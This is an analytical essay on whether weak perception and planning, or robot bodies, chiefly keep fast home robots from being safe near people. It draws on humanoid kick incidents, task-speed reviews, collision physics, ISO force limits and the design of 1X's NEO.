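# Are perception and planning what keep fast robots from being safe around people at home?

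## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

A home robot moves itself around a home and does physical work, such as carrying laundry or picking up toys. Vacuum cleaners have done a small part of this work for two decades. Humanoids, which have arms, legs and a roughly human shape, could in principle do much more, and their prices have dropped steeply, but they are strong and fast enough to hurt the people they live with. Engineers and commentators disagree about what stops such a robot from moving fast around a family without injuring anyone. One common answer is that it lacks the intelligence, because it cannot yet see people, predict where they will go and plan around them well enough.

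On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing a martial-arts routine kicked a boy in the stomach at a Children's Day event in the botanical garden of Urumqi, in north-western China. The boy doubled over in pain but had no serious injury, and his parents went to the police, as TVB News reported in *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026). Video of the kick spread around the world. The robot was probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, which is 127 cm tall and weighs about 35 kg. 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek) noted in *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) that many children were watching from close by, with no hard barrier between them and the robot.

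Accounts of what controlled the robot differ. The parents said that staff were operating it, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español. Kowal's *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (2026) describes a pre-programmed kung-fu sequence and a boy who was in its way at the wrong moment. On a G1, both can be true. The *Unitree G1 User Manual* from the German distributor MYBOTSHOP describes a base version that only a remote controller can steer. Pressing two buttons together on that controller starts a complete gesture, such as a wave or a handshake. A staff member could have started a stored kick in the same way. *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database lists the exact cause as not established.

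The G1 carries a depth camera and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances all around, so it had the hardware to detect the boy. None of these accounts shows that the robot used it for the kick. For the programmable version of the robot, MYBOTSHOP publishes a sample command that waves both arms, along with advice to clear the area around the robot. The command is a list of angles for fourteen joints at eight moments over sixteen seconds, and nothing in it refers to the surroundings. If the kick worked the same way, the boy's position had no effect on it. "Malfunction" would then be a doubtful word for such accidents, because a stored routine that plays back as recorded is working as designed. The AI-generated text of OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) uses the word for a similar case from March.

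An accident from the previous November is better documented. At a science museum in the city of Xiangyang, an employee steered a robot up to a ring of kindergarten children. It took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun, and its foot hit a five-year-old girl who had not moved, according to her mother's description of the surveillance footage in 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). She lost four teeth. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance. A human adult was responsible for perception and planning, and the robot still hit her. This is some reason to doubt that human-level intelligence would be enough by itself to make a robot safe, though a person who triggers a fixed movement has little control over it once it starts.

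A rope and a few metres of empty floor would probably have prevented both kicks. The manager of an amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that most venues keep the robot on a stage, or put up a cordon and post an attendant, though no common standard requires them to. The accidents are good evidence that a fast metal limb hurts and that children come close to it, but much weaker evidence that today's machine perception is inadequate, because the Xiangyang robot depended on its operator to see what was around it, and in Urumqi perhaps nobody was watching.

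### From sensor to motor

Robots that react to their surroundings run a control loop, a cycle of measuring and correcting that repeats many times a second. Cameras and lidar scan the scene, and perception software turns their readings into estimates of what is there, such as a table or a person walking left. Prediction software estimates the person's path over the next second or two. A planner then picks a motion that gets the job done and stays clear of where the person will probably be, and a low-level controller converts that motion into motor commands. Sensors in the joints measure how the limbs actually moved, the cameras capture the changed scene, and the cycle starts again. The robot's reaction time is the time from a change in the scene to the first change in the robot's motion. At its top speed of 2 metres per second, the G1 travels 20 cm for every tenth of a second of reaction time.

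Legged robots usually run at least two such loops at once. A very fast inner loop keeps the joints on target and the body upright, and it needs only the joint sensors and a sensor for tilt and acceleration. Only the outer loop, which uses the cameras, could respond to a child. A robot can kick, land and recover its balance with the inner loop alone, so acrobatics on a stage are poor evidence that it can detect people.

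In older designs, engineers write every stage of the loop by hand. A learned controller replaces some or all of these stages with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training sets those values. In one method, people repeatedly steer the robot through a task, and the network learns to reproduce what they did. In the other, the network tries motions, mostly in simulation, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned controller that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot actions.

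A learned controller does not necessarily detect people. A network whose only inputs are joint angles and tilt cannot respond to a toddler, however long it trains, and a network with cameras may respond badly to situations that its training did not cover. In *The Realistic Pathway to Home*, Agility Robotics, which builds the factory and warehouse humanoid Digit, attributes much of the difficulty to a lack of data. The company says that language models could learn from the huge amount of text on the internet, but no comparable data exists for the forces, joint limits, lighting and contacts of a moving body, so it has to make its own from demonstrations and simulation. It also warns that when a humanoid walks through a crowd, a person out of sight is probably steering it.

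### The argument, step by step

The case for intelligence as the main obstacle goes like this:

1. A useful home robot works fast, and over a large space that it shares with people.
2. A robot that hits a person hard enough injures that person.
3. Nobody can fence off the people in a home.
4. So the robot must avoid contact.
5. Avoiding contact at speed takes perception, prediction and planning.
6. Current systems do these three things too unreliably.
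7. So perception, prediction and planning are what chiefly keep fast robots from being safe around people at home.

No single author originated the argument in this form, but a comment in the online forum thread *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* comes close. Its writer holds that with perfect software, fairly cheap hardware could do all sorts of tasks, and that without such software, builders need soft grippers to protect what the robot handles and controlled spaces to protect the people nearby. Another participant argues from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance. Existing robots can already fold sheets and get around a cluttered room this way, so this participant concludes that the hardware is good enough and the algorithm is missing. That is a decent argument about usefulness but a weaker one about safety, since a robot under human control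 can fold sheets well and still injure someone.

Agility Robotics agrees with much of the list but doesn't draw the conclusion. It names capability, cost and safety as the three barriers to the home. It calls safety arguably the most important, and doesn't treat it as a by-product of better AI. The company reasonably considers a robot that works 95% of the time unacceptable. At that rate, a robot that passes somebody in the hallway forty times a day would fail about twice a day.

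Sellers' own warnings give some support to step 6. In *How Spot Avoids Obstacles*, Boston Dynamics warns that its four-legged robot may fail to detect moving obstacles and may collide with people even when obstacle detection is on. The Chinese manufacturer AGIBOT advertises "omnidirectional obstacle avoidance" for its G2 humanoid, but the AgiBot user manual asks owners to keep children at a safe distance. *Varnostna Navodila Unitree Humanoids*, a Slovenian distributor's safety sheet, says not to use the robots near children, pregnant women or elderly people, and recommends a distance of at least one metre. Companies write such warnings partly to limit their liability, and none of these gives a failure rate, but they do show that the sellers are not prepared to rely on the robot's own perception.

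Step 4 follows from the first three steps only if every fast collision is a hard one. None of the earlier steps justifies the word "chiefly" in step 7.

### Two routes to safety

Step 4 leaves out an approach that industry already uses, contact limiting, which makes a robot safe by keeping any collision too weak to injure. Standards call it power and force limiting. The severity of a collision depends on the speed of the moving part and on its effective mass, the mass it presents to whatever it strikes, which varies with the robot's design and posture. Slow, light and padded robots can bump into people without harming them. Contact avoidance makes a robot safe by slowing, stopping or steering away before it touches anyone. The robot's body can then be heavy and hard, but safety depends on the control loop detecting the person in time. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*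 (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that recent research pursues both approaches, using several kinds of sensor to avoid collisions and mechanisms that yield on contact to soften them.

The two combine well because a robot can move fast in an empty room and slow to a harmless speed when someone walks in, though it still has to detect that person. Stopping can also be harmful. The emergency stop on a G1 makes the motors go slack apart from some resistance, so the robot sinks to the floor and could land on a small child.

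Factories can also run a robot in a work cell, an enclosed area that people stay out of while it operates. Agility Robotics says its robots still fall, which it considers acceptable behind barriers. The layout inside a cell stays fixed, and the workers around it are trained and know where not to stand. Homes have no such enclosure, and residents and visitors are untrained. Some are toddlers who will run up to the robot out of curiosity. Furniture hides people from the robot until they are very close, a problem engineers call occlusion. People also move chairs, bags and lamps without notice. An unstructured home is one like this, which nobody has arranged for the robot.

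Spot's settings show how quickly a home's layout limits the remedies. The robot remembers obstacles that have entered its cameras' blind spots, which works for a sofa but much less well for a child who has since moved. By default, it tries to keep about 7.5 cm from nearby obstacles. Owners can add up to 50 cm to that distance, but Boston Dynamics warns that the robot may then be unable to get through doorways.

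### What "binding" means

Even if every premise is true and perception is unreliable, perception could still be the wrong thing to blame. The word "chiefly" makes step 7 a claim about the binding constraint, which is the limit whose relaxation alone would most raise the robot's safe speed. Safe speed here means the highest speed near people at which the risk of injury stays acceptably low.

Take a robot with two limits and some invented numbers. Its cameras notice people early enough for safe movement at up to 0.4 metres per second. Its brakes would allow 1.0. The owner would like 1.5. The robot has to respect both limits, so its safe speed is the lower of the two:

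safe speed = min(0.4, 1.0) = 0.4 metres per second

The cameras are the binding constraint on this robot's safe speed. Cameras twice as good would raise it from 0.4 to 0.8, while brakes twice as good would leave it at 0.4. The brakes are still a serious problem, because even with perfect cameras they would limit the robot to 1.0, short of 1.5. Which constraint binds depends on the robot and changes as engineers improve it.

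Contact limiting complicates this, because a robot needs only one of the two routes to work. If the same robot had arms so light and padded that they could hit anyone harmlessly at 0.6 metres per second, its safe speed would be 0.6, even though its cameras support only 0.4. Better perception would raise that speed only once it supported more than 0.6. So nobody can tell whether intelligence is the binding constraint by studying intelligence alone. The answer also depends on how large an improvement to perception or to the body one considers. Perfect perception or a perfectly harmless body would greatly raise the safe speed, so the useful comparison is between improvements that engineers could plausibly make.

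One rival answer is that the limit is the robot's body. If its moving parts are light and soft enough, it will nudge a person its cameras miss without injuring them. Another is that the limit is proof. A robot may already avoid people well enough, but nobody can show that its injury rate is low enough for a regulator or an insurer to accept. Agility Robotics leans this way when it defines safety as a statistical risk of injury that third parties have validated. But a lack of proof limits the speed that others will permit, which can be lower than the speed at which the robot is in fact safe. The last rival answer rejects step 1. If a robot can do the housework very slowly whenever someone is near, nobody needs the speed that makes the other limits hard to meet.

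## Does a home robot need to move fast near people?

The first premise is that a useful home robot works fast in a space it shares with people. "Fast" can describe how soon the robot finishes the job, which is mostly what an owner cares about, or how quickly its arms and body move, which affects a bystander's safety. A robot can finish sooner without moving any faster if it fumbles less and pauses less between movements.

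### How slow robots are, and how much it matters

In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reviewed what robots could do without human control. It judged concrete tasks in industry, households and navigation by the best robot available for each, whatever its shape. The review covers the robot's reliability, its speed compared with a person's, its cost and whether its skill carries over to new places and objects. It gives each task one of five grades, from "early research stage" to "production deployment". None of the six household tasks got past the third grade, "validated in lab".

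| Household task | Epoch AI's grade | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | 2.5 times slower for a sandwich; about 60% of human speed for meat on a griddle |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Up to 2 times slower |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | About 40% slower at the dishwasher for the best robot; at least 4 times slower for others |
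| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | About 10 times slower |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 60% of human speed for napkins; about 5 times slower for towels in other robots; at least 10 times slower for jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Slow, with videos often sped up as much as tenfold |

Epoch AI estimates that robots are two to ten times slower than a person, though one took about twenty times as long to fold an inside-out T-shirt. The figures are rough because much of the evidence comes from companies' own demonstrations.

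The review concludes that speed is "not the main bottleneck to deployment". It identifies the main bottleneck as transfer, a robot's ability to cope with unfamiliar objects and homes. It reasons that a robot that spends half an hour folding laundry still saves its owner the time, and that one that works while its owner is out could be five times slower than a person without losing its value. Weave Robotics already sells a robot that works at roughly this pace. Its Isaac 0 stands in one spot, plugs into the wall and takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold laundry, according to Electronics360's *US company launches laundry-folding home robot with monthly subscription* (2026).

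A robot can work slowly only if it still finishes each day's housework within the day. Housework that takes a person two hours takes ten at a fifth of human speed, which is fine. At a tenth, it takes twenty, so the robot has to work through the night. According to Epoch AI, wheeled robots run for 10 to 20 hours on a battery and the best four-legged ones for about two.

Robots also got faster during 2026, mostly outside the home. Epoch AI had estimated that a humanoid from the American company Figure sorted packages about four times slower than an average worker. ProPakistani's *Human intern beats humanoid robot at its own game* (2026) reported that in May a Figure robot lost a package-handling contest to a human intern by only 0.04 seconds per package. *GEN-1*, an April announcement from the robotics company Generalist, describes a learned controller that folds a cardboard box in 12.1 seconds,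 compared with about 34 seconds for earlier ones.

Part of the gain comes from not being limited to the pace of human teachers. Robots that learn by copying people can normally work only as fast as those people did, according to Wevolver's *Smarter, Faster, and More Human* (2026), which describes a Georgia Tech system that removes this limit. The teachers are often slow because they steer the robot from a distance, with delays, a poor view and no sense of touch. GEN-1 learned from people who wore sensors as they worked with their own hands, and then improved through practice on the robot.

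Progress on laundry has been uneven. The robotics company XYZ cut its robot's time on a folding task from about 50 seconds to about 25, according to Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026). The best evidence from homes is Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), in which a wheeled robot folded 778 garments in homes it had not seen before, in a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds each. Shorts took a little over a minute and thin long-sleeved tops nearly three. A basket of twenty garments would take the robot about 46 minutes. If a person needs 20 seconds per garment, the robot is six or seven times slower, well within Epoch AI's range.

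A French industrial laundry provides the clearest support for Epoch AI's view that slow robots can be useful. In December, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported that a robot from the startup Gobano folded white towels there for 18 hours at 68% of a human worker's rate. That equals about 12 hours of human work, or one and a half ordinary shifts. But the robot folded only towels, and a home has fewer towels to fold than a laundry.

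Robots handle objects slowly mainly because they control force poorly, rather than for safety. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, explains in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that going slowly is a way around this problem. He compares it to pushing a chair with a car, which a driver can do precisely only at a crawl. Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas moves very slowly while it grasps car parts, but gracefully when it touches only the floor. A speed limit near people would therefore barely slow today's robots during fiddly work, because their hands are already slow. It would slow them more when they cross a room or swing an arm back for the next plate, and its effect will grow as their hands get faster.

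### When slowness is a problem

Cooking requires some steps to be done on time. The roboticist Benjie Holson's list of challenges for robots, which Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up* discusses, includes frying an egg sunny-side up, and the egg keeps cooking even if the robot is slow. Epoch AI names timing as one reason cooking is hard, since a late step can ruin the dish, but it still rates the speeds robots have shown as sufficient. Timing matters only at a few moments, such as when the robot has to get the egg out of the pan. If a child walks in just then, the robot could take the pan off the heat before slowing down, provided it has time to do so safely.

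A home robot's speed sometimes matters because a person is waiting for it. When asked for breakfast in a model apartment in Wuhan in June 2026, a wheeled home robot called SeeLight S1 fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served the meal in under eight minutes (Shen and Du, 2026, *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*). Someone who cannot get out of bed might accept an eight-minute wait for breakfast but not for help getting to the toilet. Even then, the robot can do most of its fast movement away from the person. Covering the last metre at 0.25 metres per second instead of 1 adds three seconds.

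Catching a fall is much harder. A child who rolls off a bed 50 cm high reaches the floor in about a third of a second:

time = √(2 × height ÷ gravity) = √(2 × 0.5 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 0.32 seconds

Even with no reaction time, a robot one metre away would have to average more than 3 metres per second to get there in time, and Unitree's G1 has a top speed of 2 metres per second. An adult who topples over takes longer to land, but the robot would still have to start from rest, arrive fast and take hold of a possibly frail person. It could not keep the person safe by avoiding contact, because it has to make contact to catch them. A more realistic robot would walk beside an unsteady person with a hand ready, matching their pace but hardly moving relative to them.

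Slowness can also make a robot more expensive to hire by the hour. De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, describes a humanoid housekeeper from Tau Robotics that a woman in San Francisco tried at $30 an hour. If such a robot took four times as long as a human cleaner, a two-hour job would take eight hours and cost $240, more than the $175 that Epoch AI gives as the average price of a professional cleaner's visit in the United States. A person was still steering the Tau robot remotely, so the company was also paying for human time. Speed matters less for a robot that its owner has bought. Epoch AI estimates that a $20,000 robot would pay for itself in about two years by replacing a weekly cleaner. A slower robot would pay for itself just as soon if it could still finish each week's work within the week.

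In hallways, people and robots regularly have to move through the same narrow space. In Epoch AI's review, a hospital delivery robot travels at under 3 km/h and a robot that moves loads around warehouses at roughly 4 km/h, while people walk at about 5 km/h. At 3 km/h, a robot clears a six-metre hallway in about 7 seconds. At 0.25 metres per second (0.9 km/h), it needs 24 seconds, which is a long time for someone stuck behind it. Judging by the hospital robots, people seem willing to put up with something slower than walking pace, and a home robot could also wait in a doorway until the hall is clear.

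### Fast when alone, slow near people

Most of these cases call for quick work, but few call for quick movement within reach of a person. A robot could therefore run at full speed while it is alone and slow down whenever someone comes near. How much time this costs depends on how often people are near and how much the robot slows down for them:

total time = time at full speed ÷ (1 − p + p × s)

Here p is the share of the time that a person is near, and s is the robot's speed during that time as a fraction of its full speed. Suppose a chore takes 60 minutes at full speed, someone is near 30% of the time, and the robot then works at a quarter of its speed:

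60 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.25) = 60 ÷ 0.775 ≈ 77 minutes

A robot that always worked at quarter speed would need 240 minutes. It would be in people's way for three times as long, so somebody would be more likely to trip over it.

Working at full speed the whole time, including near people, would save only another 17 minutes, so that is the most that better prediction and planning could gain over the compromise on this chore. Even a robot that stopped whenever someone was near would finish in about 86 minutes.

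The result depends on where people are. If someone is sitting in the room with 30% of the toys, the robot has to do 30% of the work slowly, rather than spend 30% of the time moving slowly. It then takes 42 minutes to pick up the other toys and 72 to finish that room, or 114 in total. It could shorten this by leaving the occupied room until last. In a small flat with a toddler who follows the robot around, someone might be near it 90% of the time, and the chore would take about three hours. A pet that followed the robot would have the same effect if the robot also slowed down for pets.

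The safety of this compromise depends heavily on detecting people. A robot that misses a person stays at full speed when it should slow down. False alarms do much less harm. If the robot in the example also slowed down for a fifth of the time when nobody was near, the chore would take about 90 minutes instead of 77. Its builders can therefore set the detector to report a person even on weak evidence, although no setting eliminates misses.

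The compromise needs little prediction, because the robot can assume that anyone in view might run straight at it. It then has to start slowing at a distance from the person that depends on its reaction time and brakes. Good prediction would save minutes by letting it move fast a little longer around a man asleep on the sofa, but the robot's safety doesn't depend on that.

A child who comes around a corner can appear well inside that distance, so the robot also has to slow down near doorways and large furniture. For some chores, the owner can instead shut the robot in a room. A laundry room with a switch that stops the robot when the door opens is close to a factory work cell, so the third premise, that people in a home can't be fenced off from the robot, is too strong for those chores.

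The first premise is also too strong, at least for laundry, dishes and tidying. These chores may call for speed in a shared home, but rarely right next to a person. For them, the intelligence the robot lacks is mostly reliable detection of people, assuming that the slow speed really is harmless. The original claim is still strong where people and the robot have to work side by side at a normal pace. When a family and a robot make dinner together in a narrow kitchen, someone is near the robot the whole time, and at quarter speed an hour's cooking takes four. To work faster, the robot would have to move fast within arm's reach of people, which requires either very good prediction and planning or a body that can bump into them without hurting them.

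## How badly can a moving robot hurt someone, and can a softer body prevent it?

Bernt Børnich, the founder of the robot company 1X, believes that a home robot's safety depends mainly on its body, and 1X designed its home humanoid, NEO, accordingly. In Frick's *Tendons, Not Gears*, he says of safe interaction, "This is not an AI problem. This is a hardware problem." His position is the most serious alternative to the claim that robots mainly lack intelligence. How far he is right depends on how hard such a robot hits and how many of the injuries it could cause come from blows.

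### The physics of a collision

The harm a moving part can do depends largely on its kinetic energy:

kinetic energy = ½ × effective mass × speed²

Doubling the effective mass doubles the kinetic energy, but doubling the speed quadruples it. A hand's effective mass is usually well below the arm's total mass, because the parts near the shoulder barely move. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, tested a 14 kg arm that hit with an effective mass of only about 4 kg. Anything the hand is holding adds to the effective mass.

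Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, model a collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot's moving part, the other is the body part it hits, and the spring is the flesh. In a free impact, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move together. At that moment the flesh is under the most strain, and it has absorbed this much energy:

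energy absorbed = ½ × reduced mass × speed²

reduced mass = (robot's mass × body part's mass) ÷ (robot's mass + body part's mass)

The reduced mass is always less than the smaller of the two masses. When a robot hits a 4.5 kg head that can move freely, the flesh absorbs no more energy than a 4.5 kg object would carry at that speed, however heavy the robot is. A very heavy robot therefore hits a free head only a little harder than a moderately heavy one moving at the same speed.

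Clamping is different because a wall, a table or the floor keeps the body part from moving away. The flesh then absorbs all of the robot's energy, and the motors may keep pushing afterwards. Haddadin's team found that even a light robot can become seriously dangerous this way when its arm is nearly straight, because the arm can then press with very large forces. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 77 robot accidents in American workplaces, in which finger amputations were the most common injury from stationary robots, and leg and pelvis fractures were the most common from mobile ones. Many industrial robots are far stronger than a home robot, but homes have plenty of doors, worktops and walls that a robot could trap a hand against.

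### What crash tests found

Haddadin's team at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) drove the 14 kg arm into a crash-test dummy at speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second. Every measure of head, neck and chest injury fell in the lowest quarter of the best band in Europe's car-safety ratings. After further tests with heavier industrial robots, the team concluded that, by the car industry's measures, a robot of any mass moving at up to about 2 metres per second poses no threat to a head that is free to move.

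The best known of these is the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which combines how strongly the head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts:

HIC = duration × (average acceleration)^2.5

Duration is in seconds and acceleration in multiples of gravity. The calculation uses whichever part of the impact gives the highest result, and HIC15 limits that part to 15 milliseconds. For an average man, *A Validated Data-driven Subject and Vehicle Specific Nonlinear Biodynamic Model* (2026) puts the boundary for moderate injury at 700 and for severe injury at 1,000. But the measure comes from car crashes, and Park, Haddadin and Albu-Schäffer (2011) warn that it gives little insight into minor injuries from robots. They point to measures that give more, such as the force that breaks facial bones.

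Children are at greater risk of injury than the DLR results might suggest. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a wheeled robot into an adult dummy and a dummy of a small child, one metre tall and weighing 15 kg. The robot weighed 60 kg, or 133 kg with a dummy passenger.

| Speed at impact | Child's head (HIC15) | Risk of serious chest injury, child | Risk of shin fracture, adult |
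|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 10 | Not significant | 8% |
| 1.5 m/s | 44 | Not significant | 15% |
| 3.1 m/s | 549, a 14% risk of serious injury | 32% with the 60 kg robot, 51% with the 133 kg one | 33% |

The fall afterwards was often worse than the collision. In 7 of the 14 trials with the child dummy and one of the three with the adult, hitting the concrete floor would more likely than not have caused a serious head injury. Slower collisions did not make this less likely. The risk at home is probably lower, because a dummy can't put out its hands and few living rooms have concrete floors, but toddlers and frail old people fall easily.

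The two researchers also simulated different robots. Above 20 kg, the robot's mass made little difference to head injuries, as expected from the reduced mass, but below 10 kg the risk dropped considerably. A rubber-like cover cut the HIC by up to 93%, which is good evidence for Børnich's approach. Their model also predicts a concussion in small children from a robot moving at 0.15 metres per second. That is hard to reconcile with the HIC of 10 they measured at 1.0 metres per second.

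A small child's head is at the height of an adult-sized robot's hands and hips, so a movement that would bump an adult's thigh can hit a child in the face. Eyes need to be considered separately because no bone covers the front of them. A fingertip or spoon handle could badly injure an eye while hardly moving the head, so the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), which depends only on the head's acceleration, would stay close to zero.

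### How fast may a robot hit someone?

Standards for industrial robots use the onset of pain as their criterion, which is stricter than the car industry's. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. In 2016, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 used their results to set force and pressure limits for each part of the body. The limits are at least twice as high for contacts shorter than half a second, because flesh tolerates brief loads better. According to Zanella and colleagues, the current standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, uses the same limits.

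The permitted force leads to a top speed:

top speed = permitted force ÷ √(reduced mass × body stiffness)

Stiffness is the force needed to squeeze the flesh by a given distance. For the chest, *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists a permitted force of 140 newtons, a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre (25,000 per metre) and an effective mass of 40 kg. A brief impact doubles the permitted force to 280 newtons. For a robot arm with an effective mass of 5 kg, the reduced mass is 4.44 kg:

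280 ÷ √(4.44 × 25,000) ≈ 0.84 metres per second

With an effective mass of 1 kg, the reduced mass is 0.976 kg:

280 ÷ √(0.976 × 25,000) ≈ 1.79 metres per second

Making the arm five times lighter only slightly more than doubles its permitted speed. If the person has their back to a wall, the lower force limit applies and the chest can't move away, so the speeds drop to 0.40 and 0.89 metres per second.

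A soft cover helps by making contact less stiff, and it can also contain a sensor. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports tests of a padded skin on industrial arms. In a clamping situation where the 2016 formula allowed only 0.13 metres per second, an arm could move at 0.45 metres per second when touching the skin triggered the emergency stop. That is more than three times as fast, but only about a third of walking pace.

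These limits are only approximate, and a robot that obeys them could still hurt many people. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, swung a 13 kg pendulum at the shoulders and thighs of 37 young men, a little faster each time, until it hurt. They estimated that three-quarters of men would feel pain on the shoulder by 272 newtons with a broad, rounded surface and by 168 with a narrower one, while the standard allows 300. On the thigh, the figures were 311 and 255, against a limit of 440. However, the pendulum left nothing worse than reddened skin, and *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that the most its 40 male subjects could bear was roughly four times the force at which pain began.

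A manufacturer cannot work out from any of this how hard a robot may hit a three-year-old. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, also tested only men (90 of them). The formula can mislead too. If a child's chest has an effective mass of 10 kg instead of 40, the 5 kg arm's permitted speed rises from 0.84 to 0.97 metres per second, because a lighter body moves out of the way more easily. That would make sense only if the child could withstand the same force as an adult. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the first part of the standard excludes consumer products for the home.

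### NEO and the case for a softer body

1X's *NEO* product page lists the robot as 168 cm tall and 30 kg. In Koetsier's *Neo humanoid robot* (2026), 1X's head of product, Dar Sleeper, contrasts it with the "200-pound monsters" (about 90 kg) that many rivals build. NEO's motors pull on cords, much as muscles pull on tendons. A lattice of soft plastic cushions the body beneath a fabric suit.

The tendons matter because a gearbox can make a collision worse. Many robots use small, fast motors and gear them down. If the gears reduce the motor's speed 100 times, they multiply its inertia, or resistance to being slowed, 10,000 times at the joint, and the arm can hit as if it were much heavier. 1X describes its tendon drives as low-inertia and says a person can easily push the joints back. This should be an advantage over a stiff, heavily geared humanoid, but the DLR tests suggest the advantage is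 limited. The peak of a blow to the head lasted only 6 to 10 milliseconds, and the slight flex in the DLR arm's joints was already enough to keep most of the motors' inertia from adding to it. Making the joints even softer barely helped. For an arm like that, the remaining gains have to come from lighter limbs and better padding.

NEO's hands can reach 8.0 metres per second. 1X does not give their effective mass, but if it is 1 kg, the energy of a hand at top speed is:

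½ × 1 × 8² = 32 joules

A one-kilogram bag of sugar has this much energy, about 32 joules, after falling 3.3 metres. The formula for the chest allows about 1.6 joules. To keep the force below 280 newtons, the padding and flesh would have to compress by a total of at least 11 cm, far more than the padding on a hand could provide.

1X also states an HIC below 250, but doesn't say for which part of the robot or at what speed. A hard punch could still have an HIC below 250. Suppose the same 1 kg hand hits a 4.5 kg head at 8 metres per second, stays in contact for 5 milliseconds and doesn't bounce. The head gains about 1.5 metres per second, an average acceleration of 30 times gravity, and the HIC is only about 24. Yet the average force is 1,300 newtons, more than four times what the standard allows for a brief blow to the chest. An HIC below 250 makes a life-threatening head injury unlikely,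 but it doesn't mean that being hit by the robot is safe.

The hands can move at up to 8 metres per second, but 1X could program them never to exceed 1.8. That is faster than walking pace and should be plenty for laundry, dishes and tidying. At that speed, a padded hand with an effective mass of 1 kg could hit an adult's chest without exceeding the industrial limits. Børnich is therefore largely right about blunt, free impacts on adults, because a light body makes moderately fast movement acceptable even without any perception.

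### What padding doesn't cover

A household robot's permitted speed falls when it picks something up. 1X says NEO can carry 8 kg with one arm. Adding that load to a 1 kg hand lowers the permitted speed for contact with a person's chest from 1.79 to about 0.65 metres per second, if the load is blunt. The robot can make this adjustment without cameras because it can sense the weight through its motors.

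Sharp objects are harder to deal with, because the damage they do depends on pressure, which is force divided by area. A force of just 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of milk, applied through a knife tip of one square millimetre produces 1,000 newtons per square centimetre. In the study of 40 men, pain began at averages of 22 to 113 newtons per square centimetre, depending on the part of the body. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) note in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* that the data behind the limits in ISO 10218-2 cover only blunt contact. To start filling that gap, they swung metal wedges, edges and thin sheets, none as sharp as a kitchen knife, at pig's feet in place of human hands. The effective masses were 1.4 to 9.5 kg and the speeds 1 to 2 metres per second. In 1,080 glancing impacts they counted 107 skin cuts and 7 tendon injuries. Earlier tests with head-on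 impacts had done more damage.

When a robot holds a sharp tool, quick reactions to touch prevent injury better than padding does. Hamrikova and colleagues recount DLR experiments in which a robot pushed knives, screwdrivers and needles into soft tissue. The tools went in deep without collision detection, but with limits on force and speed the researchers saw no injuries. A pan of hot oil is worse, because if the robot stops abruptly, the oil can spill and burn a child even if the pan never touches them. Preventing such burns takes intelligence, since the robot has to recognize what it is holding and who is nearby.

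NEO's covered joints should keep fingers from getting caught in the robot, but it could still trap a hand against a cupboard. 1X says that NEO can lift 70 kg, which takes nearly 700 newtons, five times the limit for lasting pressure on the chest. At a Moscow chess tournament, an industrial arm broke a seven-year-old's finger, although its supplier said that it had a force-limiting mode and should have stopped on contact. Hamrikova and colleagues, who report the supplier's statement, blame poor integration and risk assessment, a rigid gripper and the lack of sensors for detecting people. The accident shows that contact limiting can fail in practice when an arm that may well have been safe on its own is fitted with a hard gripper and used near a child.

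A soft robot can also knock people over. If NEO walked into a free-standing 15 kg child at its normal 1.4 metres per second and the two moved on together, the child would move backwards at about 0.9 metres per second. Padding spreads that push over a longer time but hardly reduces it. The contact-limiting formula doesn't account for a person's balance, so a nudge can be painless and still cause a fall that breaks a hip. The remedies, slowing down near people or avoiding them, again depend on detecting them in time.

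### When the robot itself falls

A walking robot can also fall on someone. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types. The most common was a fall onto a person, with 18 cases, which suggests that such falls are not rare. Next came blows from an arm or torso, with 15, and movements caused by a perception error, with 13. These types mix causes with outcomes, since a perception error can also lead to a blow from an arm. The counts therefore can't show what share of accidents better perception would prevent.

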